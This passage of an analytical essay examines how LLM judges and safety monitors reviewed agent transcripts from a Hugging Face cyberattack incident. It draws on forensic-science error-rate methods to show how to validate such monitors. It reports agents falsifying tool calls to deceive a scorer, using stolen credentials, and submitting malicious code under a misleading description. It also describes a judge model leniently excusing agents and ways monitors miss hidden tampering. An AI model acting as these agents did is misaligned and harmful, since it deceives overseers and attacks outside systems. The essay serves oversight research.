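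The sweep for deception made a worse error. Agents had worked out how to make their transcripts show false results, so that one command appeared to have run when a different one had. An early version of the sweep missed this completely. The investigators discovered the tampering through follow-up analysis and added a sweep specifically for it. The definition of deception may partly explain the error, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and a judge looking for attempts to deceive people could reasonably have passed over that. But the new sweep also missed cases, including falsified tool calls by the agent that had founded the main message board.

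The estimates also depended on what was counted. Some early estimates put the share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts at around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of interfering with the scorer. The later sweep gave a figure of about 20%, which METR considers too low because Sol seems to have interpreted its instructions narrowly. Both figures could be correct under different definitions, so readers of a report need the definition to interpret either one.

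The investigators had a similar problem with a separate classifier. They used GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, to sort messages from the board by project, using a scheme with 56 subcategories that an analysis agent had devised. Terra was very unreliable at telling messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two groups in their charts. This was the right decision, since a broad category that the classifier can recognise is more useful than two narrow ones that it mixes up. They also say they never inspected how much surrounding context Terra received with each message.

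Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were cruder. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for anything interesting and found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims proved unfounded when people checked them.

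METR believes, probably correctly, that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had enough time. Without Sol, three people would realistically have read a tiny fraction of the transcripts over six days, and they would almost certainly have missed more than Sol did.

### Leniency towards the agents

A judge that consistently errs in one direction is more dangerous than one that errs at random. Random errors tend to even out over many transcripts, but running a biased judge again will produce the same mistake. METR found that Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

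In the clearest example, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository as a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review). It described the change as temporary network diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was, because the message board had approved the change. The board consisted of the other agents, most of which were taking part in the attack.

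Sol was an awkward judge because it was one of the two models involved in the incident. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the unreleased research model for nearly all the rest, so Sol was mostly reading the work of another OpenAI model. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained that model, so outsiders can't tell how closely the two are related. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also worried that reading so many transcripts about agents helping each other could make Sol more inclined to do the same.

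If Sol was lenient, it would tend to excuse or miss misconduct. That makes the conclusion that hundreds of agents joined the attack more convincing, but it weakens the conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because Sol may have missed some of the deception.

METR gives an impression of Sol's leniency and a few examples but no measurement, so it is hard to say how lenient Sol was. A judge that was too trusting of every agent would also look much the same as one that favoured related agents. Rerunning the sweeps with another developer's model would help to distinguish the two, as would giving Sol comparable transcripts from unrelated agents.

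### Do judges favour their own kind?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output, and several recent experiments have tried to measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. A model might rank its own answer highly because the answer is good, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names weakened the effect slightly, so hiding them does little to prevent it.

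Medical answers are partly a matter of taste, and a model that favours a certain style will both write in it and reward it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) removed taste as a factor by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. Judges also favoured models from their own family, which is more relevant to Sol and the research model.

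GPT-5 was the extreme case. It judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, the best score of the twelve judges, yet it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of an unrelated model. A judge with a low overall error rate can therefore still be badly biased about particular agents. In a medical test, Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was worse for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. This matters in a sweep for misbehaviour, where all the criteria describe faults.

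Much of this has a more innocent explanation. A model that gets a question wrong will often judge answers to it badly, and may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often favoured that one too. Such confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the earlier experiments they repeated, though some bias remained. Most of the models they tested were much smaller or older than Sol.

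The distinction matters mainly when an investigator chooses a remedy. If a judge favours related models, a model from another developer should do better, but if it errs only because the cases are hard, another model of similar ability may make the same errors. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Disagreement between judges also helped to identify the criteria most prone to bias, so investigators could at least use a panel to decide which entries to read first.

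None of these experiments involved searching the transcript of a long cyberattack. They make it reasonable to suspect that Sol was lenient toward OpenAI's models, but they can't be used to estimate how lenient.

### How wording and presentation change a verdict

A closer comparison is *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026), which asked models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and leaks of confidential documents. The same action appeared either in a fresh conversation, as material from the user, or as something the model itself had just done. Models often rated it as safer when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the fresh conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own. In one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve the change when it appeared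 as their own.

A sweep should avoid most of this effect because the judge reads the transcript in a new conversation. But the software that runs the sweep has to present the transcript as outside material. The bias could return if the software loaded the agent's actions as the judge's own earlier turns, an easy mistake to make with conversation records.

Khullar and colleagues also found that telling a model who had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem to contradict this. They had ten models choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 and then rate each other's choices. The models wrote no new text, so a judge could not recognise its own style. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of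 the choices and the strictness of the judges. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own than when it was attributed to another language model, whether or not the label was true.

The two results are closer than they sound, because 0.4 points out of seven is proportionally only slightly more than half a point out of ten. Khullar and colleagues call the effect small because they compare it with the much larger one they found for presentation. A shift of that size could push a borderline entry below a threshold, but it won't make an obvious break-in look innocent. The name of a model can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them.

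*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning can also change a judge's verdict, even when the agent's actions stay the same. This fits what METR saw with the malicious pull request, where the second analysis agent accepted the idea that the board's approval made a difference.

### Long transcripts

The length of a transcript also causes errors. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) started with transcripts in which an agent read a user's emails and paid the friends she owed money. They padded these with harmless searches, some to more than 50,000 tokens, and made two versions of each. The agent behaved properly in one version and broke a rule in the other, for instance by splitting a forbidden $9,500 payment into three smaller ones. Seven Claude models rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for how suspicious it was.

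Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the guilty versions clearly higher ratings when transcripts were short, but the difference almost vanished past 50,000 tokens. The usual problem was too much suspicion, with some judges rating harmless transcripts as worse than guilty ones. METR described the opposite problem, leniency, so an investigator can't apply one simple correction to every judge.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess most of the transcripts in the split-payment test, apparently because it mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. Refusals are a risk in any search for criminal behaviour, because software that records only flags will make a refusal look like a clean result. OpenAI's cyber classifiers also interfered with the Hugging Face investigators' work. OpenAI gave the investigators access to Sol without those classifiers, and METR describes this access as crucial.

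Yang and colleagues found that dividing the work between two models helped a lot. The first read the whole transcript and made a neutral list of the relevant facts. The second saw only the list and gave the rating. This restored a gap of more than 1.5 points in most tests, even with the longest transcripts. It worked less well for split payments, because a neutral list sometimes made them look like three ordinary transfers.

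The padding was artificial and the models are now old, so Sol probably handles 50,000 tokens much better, but the transcripts it reviewed were often many times longer. METR thinks the tampering sweep missed cases mostly because the falsification was complex and happened in background processes that were hard for Sol to track. An agent would start a program that altered the result of a later command. If those two events fell in different context windows, Sol never processed them together.

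### Contextual bias in forensic examiners

Human experts also let irrelevant information affect their judgment. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2006 by the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues. They gave five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints each and told them it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. In fact, each pair came from a real case in which the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. This time, only one examiner called the pair a match. Three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide.

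Five examiners is a very small sample, and the Mayfield story was an unusually strong hint. In 2011 Dror and Greg Hampikian, a biologist, ran a test closer to ordinary work, using a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The original analysts, who knew that another man was testifying against the suspect as part of a plea deal, had concluded that the suspect could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without the background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion. Differences between laboratories might explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all.

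Dror and others developed a remedy that controls what examiners learn and when they learn it. In linear sequential unmasking, an examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records what it shows before seeing the suspect's print. A case manager who knows the full story passes on other details only if the examination requires them. The examiner never hears about a confession, for example, and so doesn't have to try to ignore it.

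LLM judges are easier to protect from bias than people in one respect, because whoever runs the sweep controls every word the judge receives. The judge also does not remember earlier sessions unless someone supplies the record. Dror's team had to find old cases that examiners would no longer recognise, but investigators can run the same thousand transcripts through a judge with and without a particular detail and measure how much the verdicts change.

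A judge does not need to know which model produced a transcript, that the transcript comes from a famous attack, or what the investigators expect to find, and these details are easy to leave out. Even without the model's name, though, a judge might recognise a related model's output. Chae and colleagues used a very simple program to identify which of ten models had made a selection, and it was right about half the time from the choices alone.

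Deciding whether to withhold the agent's reasoning is harder, because the reasoning can bias the judge but is the only evidence for some questions. A judge needs only the code and its description to decide whether an agent submitted malicious code under a misleading description. It could rate those first and see the reasoning afterwards, as an examiner would under Dror's procedure. But to decide whether an agent considered alerting humans, the judge has to read the reasoning. Investigators would therefore need to decide separately for each sweep what to withhold.

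The two-model method in *Paranoid Monitors* resembles Dror's case manager because one model selects what the other sees. It also shows the main risk of withholding information, which is that whoever filters it may remove something important.

People who check a judge's work need similar protection. A reviewer who has already read "5 out of 5, clear deception" is much like an examiner who has heard about the confession. It would be better to give reviewers a mixture of flagged and unflagged passages with the ratings hidden, and show them the judge's verdict after they have recorded their own. The Hugging Face investigators could rarely do this, because they usually found passages through an analysis agent's account of them.

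### What a judge's explanation can establish

Sol wrote an explanation for every entry it flagged and a justification for every rating. Experiments have shown that such text can leave out what determined the answer, so it may not be a reliable record of how Sol reached its verdicts.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same weakness to some degree. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint added to a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

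A language model produces its output one token after another, so a justification that comes after a rating cannot have contributed to it. Reasoning that comes before the rating can affect it, but so may other things in the input, such as a label or the position of an action in the conversation. To test whether a stated reason mattered, an investigator can change the fact it cites and run the judge again. If Sol's stated reason for a 5 is that the agent used stolen credentials, and the rating is still 5 when the credentials are the agent's own, the explanation was at best incomplete.

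People can also be unreliable when they explain their own judgements. The fingerprint examiners in Dror's study could presumably have defended their new conclusions by pointing to details of the ridges. But a court can put an examiner under oath and ask what else they knew about the case, whereas asking an AI judge the same question only generates another explanation.

Explanations can still help an investigator find relevant entries. Anyone with the transcript can check Sol's description of what was happening in an entry, but nobody can tell by reading whether its justification for the rating reflects how Sol reached it. An investigator should therefore use the explanation to find the entry and cite the entry in the finding. In the malicious pull request case, the analysis agent's account left out the deception, but the evidence of it was in the agent's own description of the code.

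## Measuring how often a single verdict is wrong

An investigator who can read the flagged transcript usually doesn't need the monitor's error rates. They matter when nobody can check the verdict by reading the transcript, for instance because the developer has deleted it, or because a sweep returned thousands of flags and three people have six days to review them. The investigator then needs to know how often this kind of verdict is wrong, which a court applying the *Daubert* factors would also want to know. Measuring this requires running the monitor on cases where the correct verdict is already known.

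### What a flag does to the odds

For a monitor that outputs only yes or no, the likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the runs in which an agent attacked an outside system and 0.1% of the runs in which it did not. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.001, or 900, so a flag is 900 times as probable if the attack happened as if it didn't.

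Most of a monitor's flags can be false even if it rarely flags harmless runs. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of runs in which agents attacked something and 0.1% of harmless runs. If agents attacked something in 5 runs out of 100,000, the monitor would flag, on average, 4.5 of those five and about 100 of the 99,995 harmless runs, so only about 4% of its flags would be true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Before anyone looks at the flag, the odds that a run contains an attack are about 1 to 20,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 900 gives odds of 900 to 20,000, or a probability of about 4%. A flag from this monitor would meet the civil standard of proof (more likely true than false) only if attacks occurred in more than about 1 in 900 runs.

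If a monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%, concluding that any one of its flags is 99.9% certain to be right is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that a harmless run is flagged with the chance that a flagged run is harmless. The error is large at the scale on which developers work. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that the monitor OpenAI described in March 2026 had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs. At a 0.1% false positive rate, every ten million harmless runs would produce 10,000 false flags.

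The same monitor would look far better on the agents that used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. If 700 of those 1,200 agents joined the attack, the monitor would flag 630 of them and, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, probably none of the other 500. But that rate would almost certainly rise. The agents that did not join were reading messages about stolen credentials and may have discussed them, so their transcripts would resemble an attack much more than an ordinary coding run does. If the monitor flagged a fifth of these agents, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4.5. About 86% of the flags would still be true, mainly because most of the agents had joined the attack.

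An investigator therefore needs to estimate how common the behaviour was, using evidence other than the flag. DNA laboratories usually leave that estimate to the court and report only the likelihood ratio. An incident report could do the same if it also warned readers that a ratio of 900 is not a probability.

If the monitor's record includes a rating, the investigator can calculate a separate ratio for each rating by dividing the share of true cases that receive it by the share of harmless cases that do. A 5 out of 5 normally deserves more weight than a 3, and a single ratio for "flagged" doesn't reflect that difference. This requires a larger study because the test cases are spread over more categories.

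### What reviewers can learn from flags alone

The easiest way to check a monitor is to read the transcripts it flagged. In the example, reviewers would read about 105 transcripts and find four or five attacks. This would give them the monitor's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. It would also give them a good estimate of the false positive rate, because nearly all of the 100,000 runs are harmless, so 100 false flags is a rate of about 0.1%.

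Reviewers who read only the transcripts a monitor flagged would learn nothing about its sensitivity, the share of attacks it catches, because they would not see the attacks it missed. If the monitor caught five attacks, they would read the same transcripts whether it missed none, for a sensitivity of 100%, or missed fifty, for a sensitivity of about 9%.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs rarely uncovers missed attacks when attacks are uncommon. Even with fifty missed attacks, a reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged runs would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold improves the odds, but it does not help find attacks that the monitor scored as completely harmless.

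Cases that other people noticed are a better source. OpenAI reported that its March monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported. This is some evidence of sensitivity, but only for behaviour obvious enough for an employee to notice while doing something else. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system.

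### Designing a study for one disputed verdict

Forensic scientists already have a design for this problem, the black-box study, which PCAST recommended. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* explains that researchers can calculate error rates from these studies because they know the true answers and the examiners do not.

The FBI Laboratory's firearms study is a useful model because the researchers published their methods in detail. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) tested 173 American examiners on 8,640 comparisons. For each comparison, the examiner received a bullet or cartridge case and two others from a known gun, and had to decide whether the same gun had fired all three. The researchers knew the answers without examining the marks on the bullets because they had collected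 the specimens themselves, from 28,250 test shots.

Investigators can imitate this by staging the behaviour. If the disputed verdict concerns malicious code submitted to an outside repository, they can have agents submit such code in a sandbox and confirm from the repository's records that it arrived. The weakness of staged runs is that the agent is following an order. Its reasoning may mention the order, or may lack the gradual self-justification of an agent that drifted into the behaviour unprompted. Real cases confirmed from server logs are better, but there are usually few of them.

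#### Resemblance to the incident

Monson and colleagues made their test hard on purpose. They used pistols with consecutively made parts, which leave similar marks, and steel ammunition, which marks less readily than softer metals. They argue that the resulting error rates may be an upper bound for ordinary casework.

The harmless cases used to validate a monitor should resemble what the disputed run would have been if the agent had behaved properly. For the Hugging Face incident, that means agents exploiting the targets they were assigned, agents reading the message board without joining in, and authorised security tests. Three thousand ordinary coding runs are easy to collect and will probably produce almost no false flags, but that result does not apply to a disputed run from ExploitGym, where the task requires agents to hack. The cases of real misbehaviour should also match the disputed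 run in length, tools and whether the transcript includes the agent's reasoning, since all of these can change what a monitor catches.

The study should exclude transcripts that the developer used to adjust the monitor, because a monitor tuned on an incident will usually do well on that incident.

#### Blinding and scoring

In the firearms study, the staff who communicated with examiners knew nothing about individual specimens, and the staff who prepared and scored the specimens had no contact with examiners. The equivalent for a monitor is to have one group assemble and label the transcripts and another run the judge, without showing the judge's output to anyone who is still labelling.

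Monson and colleagues could not hide the study from the examiners, partly because the rules on human research required their consent. Examiners who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Investigators can avoid this problem with an LLM judge by mixing the test transcripts into an ordinary sweep, in the same format as the other transcripts.

The scoring rule should require the judge to identify the right behaviour, not just the right transcript. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI judges that searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user was becoming unhappy, then assessed whether the model had done something wrong. In one conversation, the model had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The system flagged the conversation because it mistook the distress expressed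 in the message for the user's own. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. Counting such catches as successes would overstate how often the system would find other scams, because the next scam message might contain no distress.

#### A threshold fixed in advance

Anyone who chooses a threshold after seeing the scores can get almost any sensitivity they like. With twenty true cases, they can set the threshold just below the lowest of the twenty scores and report 100%. The usual safeguard is to choose the threshold on one set of transcripts, write it down, and measure the error rates on another set.

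The investigators then have to use the same threshold in the case itself. Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they lower their standard for calling a match because the other evidence against the suspect seems strong. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that examiners are badly placed to do this, since they usually know only what police and prosecutors tell them, and that it puts innocent suspects at greater risk of false incrimination. Examiners who lower their standard should at least disclose it, according to the paper. OpenAI disclosed that it had made its monitor more sensitive for the reviews after the incident. Error rates measured before that change no longer apply, and the false positive rate has probably gone up.

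### When the human labels are wrong

Staging is not always possible, and many studies rely on human reviewers to decide what each transcript shows. The reviewers' mistakes limit what a study can establish, particularly for a monitor with a very low error rate.

Suppose reviewers label 3,000 transcripts as harmless but overlook real misbehaviour in three of them. A perfect monitor would flag those three, and the study would count them as false positives. The measured false positive rate would be 0.1%, and with the usual allowance for chance, the researchers could claim only that the true rate was below about 0.26%. Improving the monitor would not change this result, because the errors are in the labels.

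Researchers often check the reviewers' labels by rereading only the transcripts on which the monitor and the reviewers disagreed. This favors the monitor, because it corrects labels that wrongly counted against the monitor but doesn't catch cases that both the monitor and the reviewers missed. A fairer procedure would also include a random sample of agreements, without telling the people rereading them which transcripts were disagreements.

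When agents falsify their own tool calls in a transcript, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, a human reader may well label the transcript harmless. If the judge makes the same mistake, the study counts its verdict as correct and overstates its sensitivity to the agents that were best at hiding. Checking the transcripts against network and server logs that the agents could not edit would reveal at least some of these cases.

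Even experts do not always reach the same decision when they judge the same evidence twice. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners some of the same fingerprint pairs again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive. Labels for AI misbehaviour are unlikely to be more consistent, since reviewers have to judge such things as whether an agent understood that something was out of scope. At least two people should label each transcript independently, and if they still disagree after discussing it, they should label it "unclear".

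### How many test cases are enough

A monitor can make no errors in a study and still have an error rate above zero. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it raises no false alarm on *n* independent harmless items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so researchers use 3 ÷ *n* as an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. For example, zero false alarms in about 3,000 harmless items gives an upper limit of about 0.1%.

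A single false alarm raises the required sample from 3,000 items to about 4,700. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without one, so a cautious investigator would plan a larger study from the start.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely because true cases are scarce. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 true cases, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If it caught 90 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 82% and 95%.

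How much a monitor's sensitivity matters depends on what the investigator wants to prove. If the claim is that a particular agent did something, the evidence is a flag. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 680 if sensitivity is 68% and 990 if it is 99%, a difference that would change few conclusions. The false positive rate matters much more, because cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% multiplies the ratio by ten. If the claim is that the agent did *not* do something, the evidence is a missing flag, and sensitivity matters more. A missing flag is far less reassuring from a monitor that misses 32% of cases than from one that misses 1%. An investigator with a limited budget should spend it on testing the monitor with harmless transcripts for the first kind of claim and with true cases for the second.

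The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Three thousand transcripts generated from thirty scenarios contain much less information than three thousand independent ones, because a judge that misunderstands one scenario may get all hundred versions wrong. Errors also cluster among human examiners. In the firearms study, 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors on bullets, while one wrongly matched 4 of 18 non-matching sets. Monson and colleagues allowed for this clustering and put the false positive rate for bullets between 0.3% and 1.4%. Treating every comparison as independent would have given a range of about 0.4% to 1.1%, which is too narrow.

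Labour is likely to be the main cost. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per transcript, labelling 3,000 transcripts takes 1,000 hours, and a second independent reviewer doubles that. This might be acceptable for short coding sessions, but many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 3,000 transcripts of that length once would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

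By comparison, running the judge over the same three billion tokens would be cheap, costing $15,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Investigators who need to show a low false positive rate on long transcripts therefore have to identify most of their harmless cases without reading them, for example by choosing runs whose network logs show no outside connection.

The incident itself would not supply enough transcripts from innocent agents to establish a very low false positive rate. Assuming one transcript per agent, only about 600 of the transcripts that the outside investigators received came from agents that did not join the attack. If a judge had flagged none of them, that would have shown only that its false positive rate was below 0.5%. With a sensitivity of 90%, its likelihood ratio would be at least 180, so a flag would still be good evidence against an agent in this group, where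 more than half were guilty.

### Fingerprints and the six false matches

Fingerprint examiners once had no error rates to report. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* describes past claims that the method was "infallible" or had a "zero error rate" in the hands of an experienced examiner.

Bradford Ulery and three colleagues published the first large test of fingerprint examiners in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744. When the prints came from different people and the examiner considered the mark good enough to use, examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons (about 0.1%). When the prints came from the same person, they wrongly excluded that person 7.5% of the time. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* summarises a later study of palm prints that found the same imbalance, with 0.7%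 false positives and 9.5% false negatives. The review attributes this to examiners' preference for avoiding false matches, even if they miss more true ones.

Developers have good reason to set safety monitors to flag too much rather than too little, since a miss is usually worse for them than a false alarm. A threshold that suits live monitoring may therefore be wrong for deciding afterwards whether a particular agent was responsible.

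PCAST's figure of 1 in 306 for fingerprint errors comes from the same six false matches. The panel excluded the comparisons in which examiners reached no conclusion, which reduced the total from 4,083 to 3,628, and then took the upper end of the confidence interval. Excluding inconclusive answers barely affected this result, but it has a large effect in firearms studies.

### Scoring inconclusive answers

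Examiners in the firearms study could identify a gun, eliminate it or choose one of three kinds of inconclusive answer. Among the 2,842 usable comparisons of bullets from different guns, they made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive calls. These counts produce three very different error rates:

- 0.7%, if an inconclusive answer counts as an acceptable response, as it does in the study;
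- 2.0%, if the inconclusive answers are left out, as PCAST did with fingerprints;
- 66%, if every inconclusive answer counts as an error.

Critics of the first method, including Itiel Dror, have argued that "inconclusive" can be a mistake when the marks contain enough information for an answer, and that it gives examiners a safe answer when they know they are being scored. Examiners reply that some bullets are too poorly marked to judge, and that forcing a decision would produce errors that never happen in casework. Both arguments have some merit. Monson and colleagues chose guns and ammunition that make comparisons difficult, and 7% of their examiners worked under laboratory policies that could prevent them from eliminating a gun based on its individual marks. Still, a 66% error rate misdescribes examiners who made 20 false matches, and 0.7% is not entirely satisfactory either, because the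 same examiners failed to clear the wrong gun two times out of three.

Much of the disagreement disappears if each answer gets its own likelihood ratio. The study's counts for bullets are detailed enough to calculate them.

| Examiner's answer | Share when the gun was the same | Share when it was different | Likelihood ratio for "same gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | 109 |
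| Inconclusive, some agreement | 9.0% | 9.4% | 0.96 |
| Inconclusive, no clear lean | 8.9% | 29.8% | 0.30 |
| Inconclusive, some disagreement | 2.6% | 26.2% | 0.10 |
| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | 0.09 |

A ratio below 1 is evidence that the guns were different. An inconclusive answer with some disagreement was almost as strong evidence of different guns as an outright elimination, while one with some agreement was not evidence either way. A jury that heard only "inconclusive" might wrongly take the first kind as neutral or the second as a weak match.

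LLM judges also sometimes give a middling rating, say the evidence is unclear, refuse the task or reach their length limit before the end of a transcript. A validation report should give the count for each outcome, separately for cases of real misbehaviour and harmless cases, so that readers can calculate the rates in the way they think fair. A refusal may be weak evidence of misbehaviour if the judge refuses more often when a transcript contains a real crime.

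How to score an uncertain answer also depends on how the investigation handles it. An uncertain answer on a true case is a miss if the investigation treats uncertain as clean, but only a referral if a person reads every uncertain transcript.

### Error rates that developers have published

Published figures are rarely enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for an agent's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current internal system, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. The lowest layer uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. The layers above it are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming.

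These tests can measure different things, so a rate from one cannot stand in for a rate from another. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks provide cases of actual misbehaviour, so they can be used to measure the monitors' sensitivity to known kinds. An audit of ordinary traffic is better for measuring the false positive rate. Red-teaming shows how well the monitors hold up against an agent or person trying to evade them.

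When a monitoring system has several layers and each examines only what the layer below it escalates, an attack reaches a person only if every layer catches it. Four layers that each caught 90% of the attacks they received would together catch about 66%. An investigator therefore needs the error rates of the whole chain to interpret a verdict from the top layer, and especially to interpret the absence of one.

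*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* tested how well probes, the lowest layer, can detect high-stakes conversations on their own. The best designs had an average AUROC above 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 91% of the time. But with the false positive rate held to 1%, the probes caught only about 43% of the high-stakes cases, against 55% for a much larger language model with written instructions. Dividing by the false positive rate gives likelihood ratios of 43 and 55. With 5 true cases in 100,000, about 0.2% of the probe's flags would be true. Such a probe makes sense as a low-compute filter that selects what a better monitor should read, which its developers also recommend.

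OpenAI has also tested LLM judges against labels from human experts. Sheahan had judges rate the severity of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of the older o3 and o1 models, and it had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, for detecting real problems. The test set contained a larger share of problem cases than real traffic does, so precision, and therefore F1, would be lower in use. For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 0.92 if half the cases were true, but the same judge would have an F1 of about 0.03 if one case in a thousand were true. Converting an F1 score into a likelihood ratio requires knowing the mix of cases and either the precision or the sensitivity.

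The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, from April 2025, gives a clearer figure for a monitor that blocks help with biological weapons. Testers spent about 1,000 hours producing dangerous conversations, and OpenAI simulated the monitor on 309 of them. The monitor missed 4, a sensitivity of 98.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 96.7% to 99.6%). OpenAI noted that the test did not cover attackers who try a new approach after the monitor blocks them. Because the test contained only dangerous conversations, it could not measure false positives.

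Anthropic has published figures for both kinds of error in its constitutional classifiers, which block attempts to trick its models into helping with dangerous weapons. In 2025 tests, an early version reduced the share of synthetic attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A newer version, described in January 2026, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Since genuine attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, these refusals are nearly all false positives.

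To obtain a likelihood ratio for a disputed conversation about chemistry, an investigator would have to run the classifier on innocent conversations about chemistry. In the 2025 figures, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and dividing that by the 0.38% figure for ordinary traffic gives a ratio of about 250. But the attacks were synthetic and concerned weapons, while the ordinary traffic was mostly about other things. A chemistry teacher's question about toxic gases is much more likely to be falsely flagged than a request for a recipe.

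## Counting cases, and what a search that finds nothing shows

The error rates that help an investigator weigh a single flag also affect any count of flags. The count includes harmless runs the monitor flagged by mistake and leaves out cases it missed, so it matches the true number of cases only if the two kinds of error cancel out.

### Correcting a count for known error rates

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses the monitor's specificity, which is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged, or 1 minus the false positive rate:

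true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a share *t* of runs contains the behaviour, the monitor correctly flags a share *t* × sensitivity of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity). The correction formula comes from setting the sum of these two shares equal to the total flagged share and solving for *t*.

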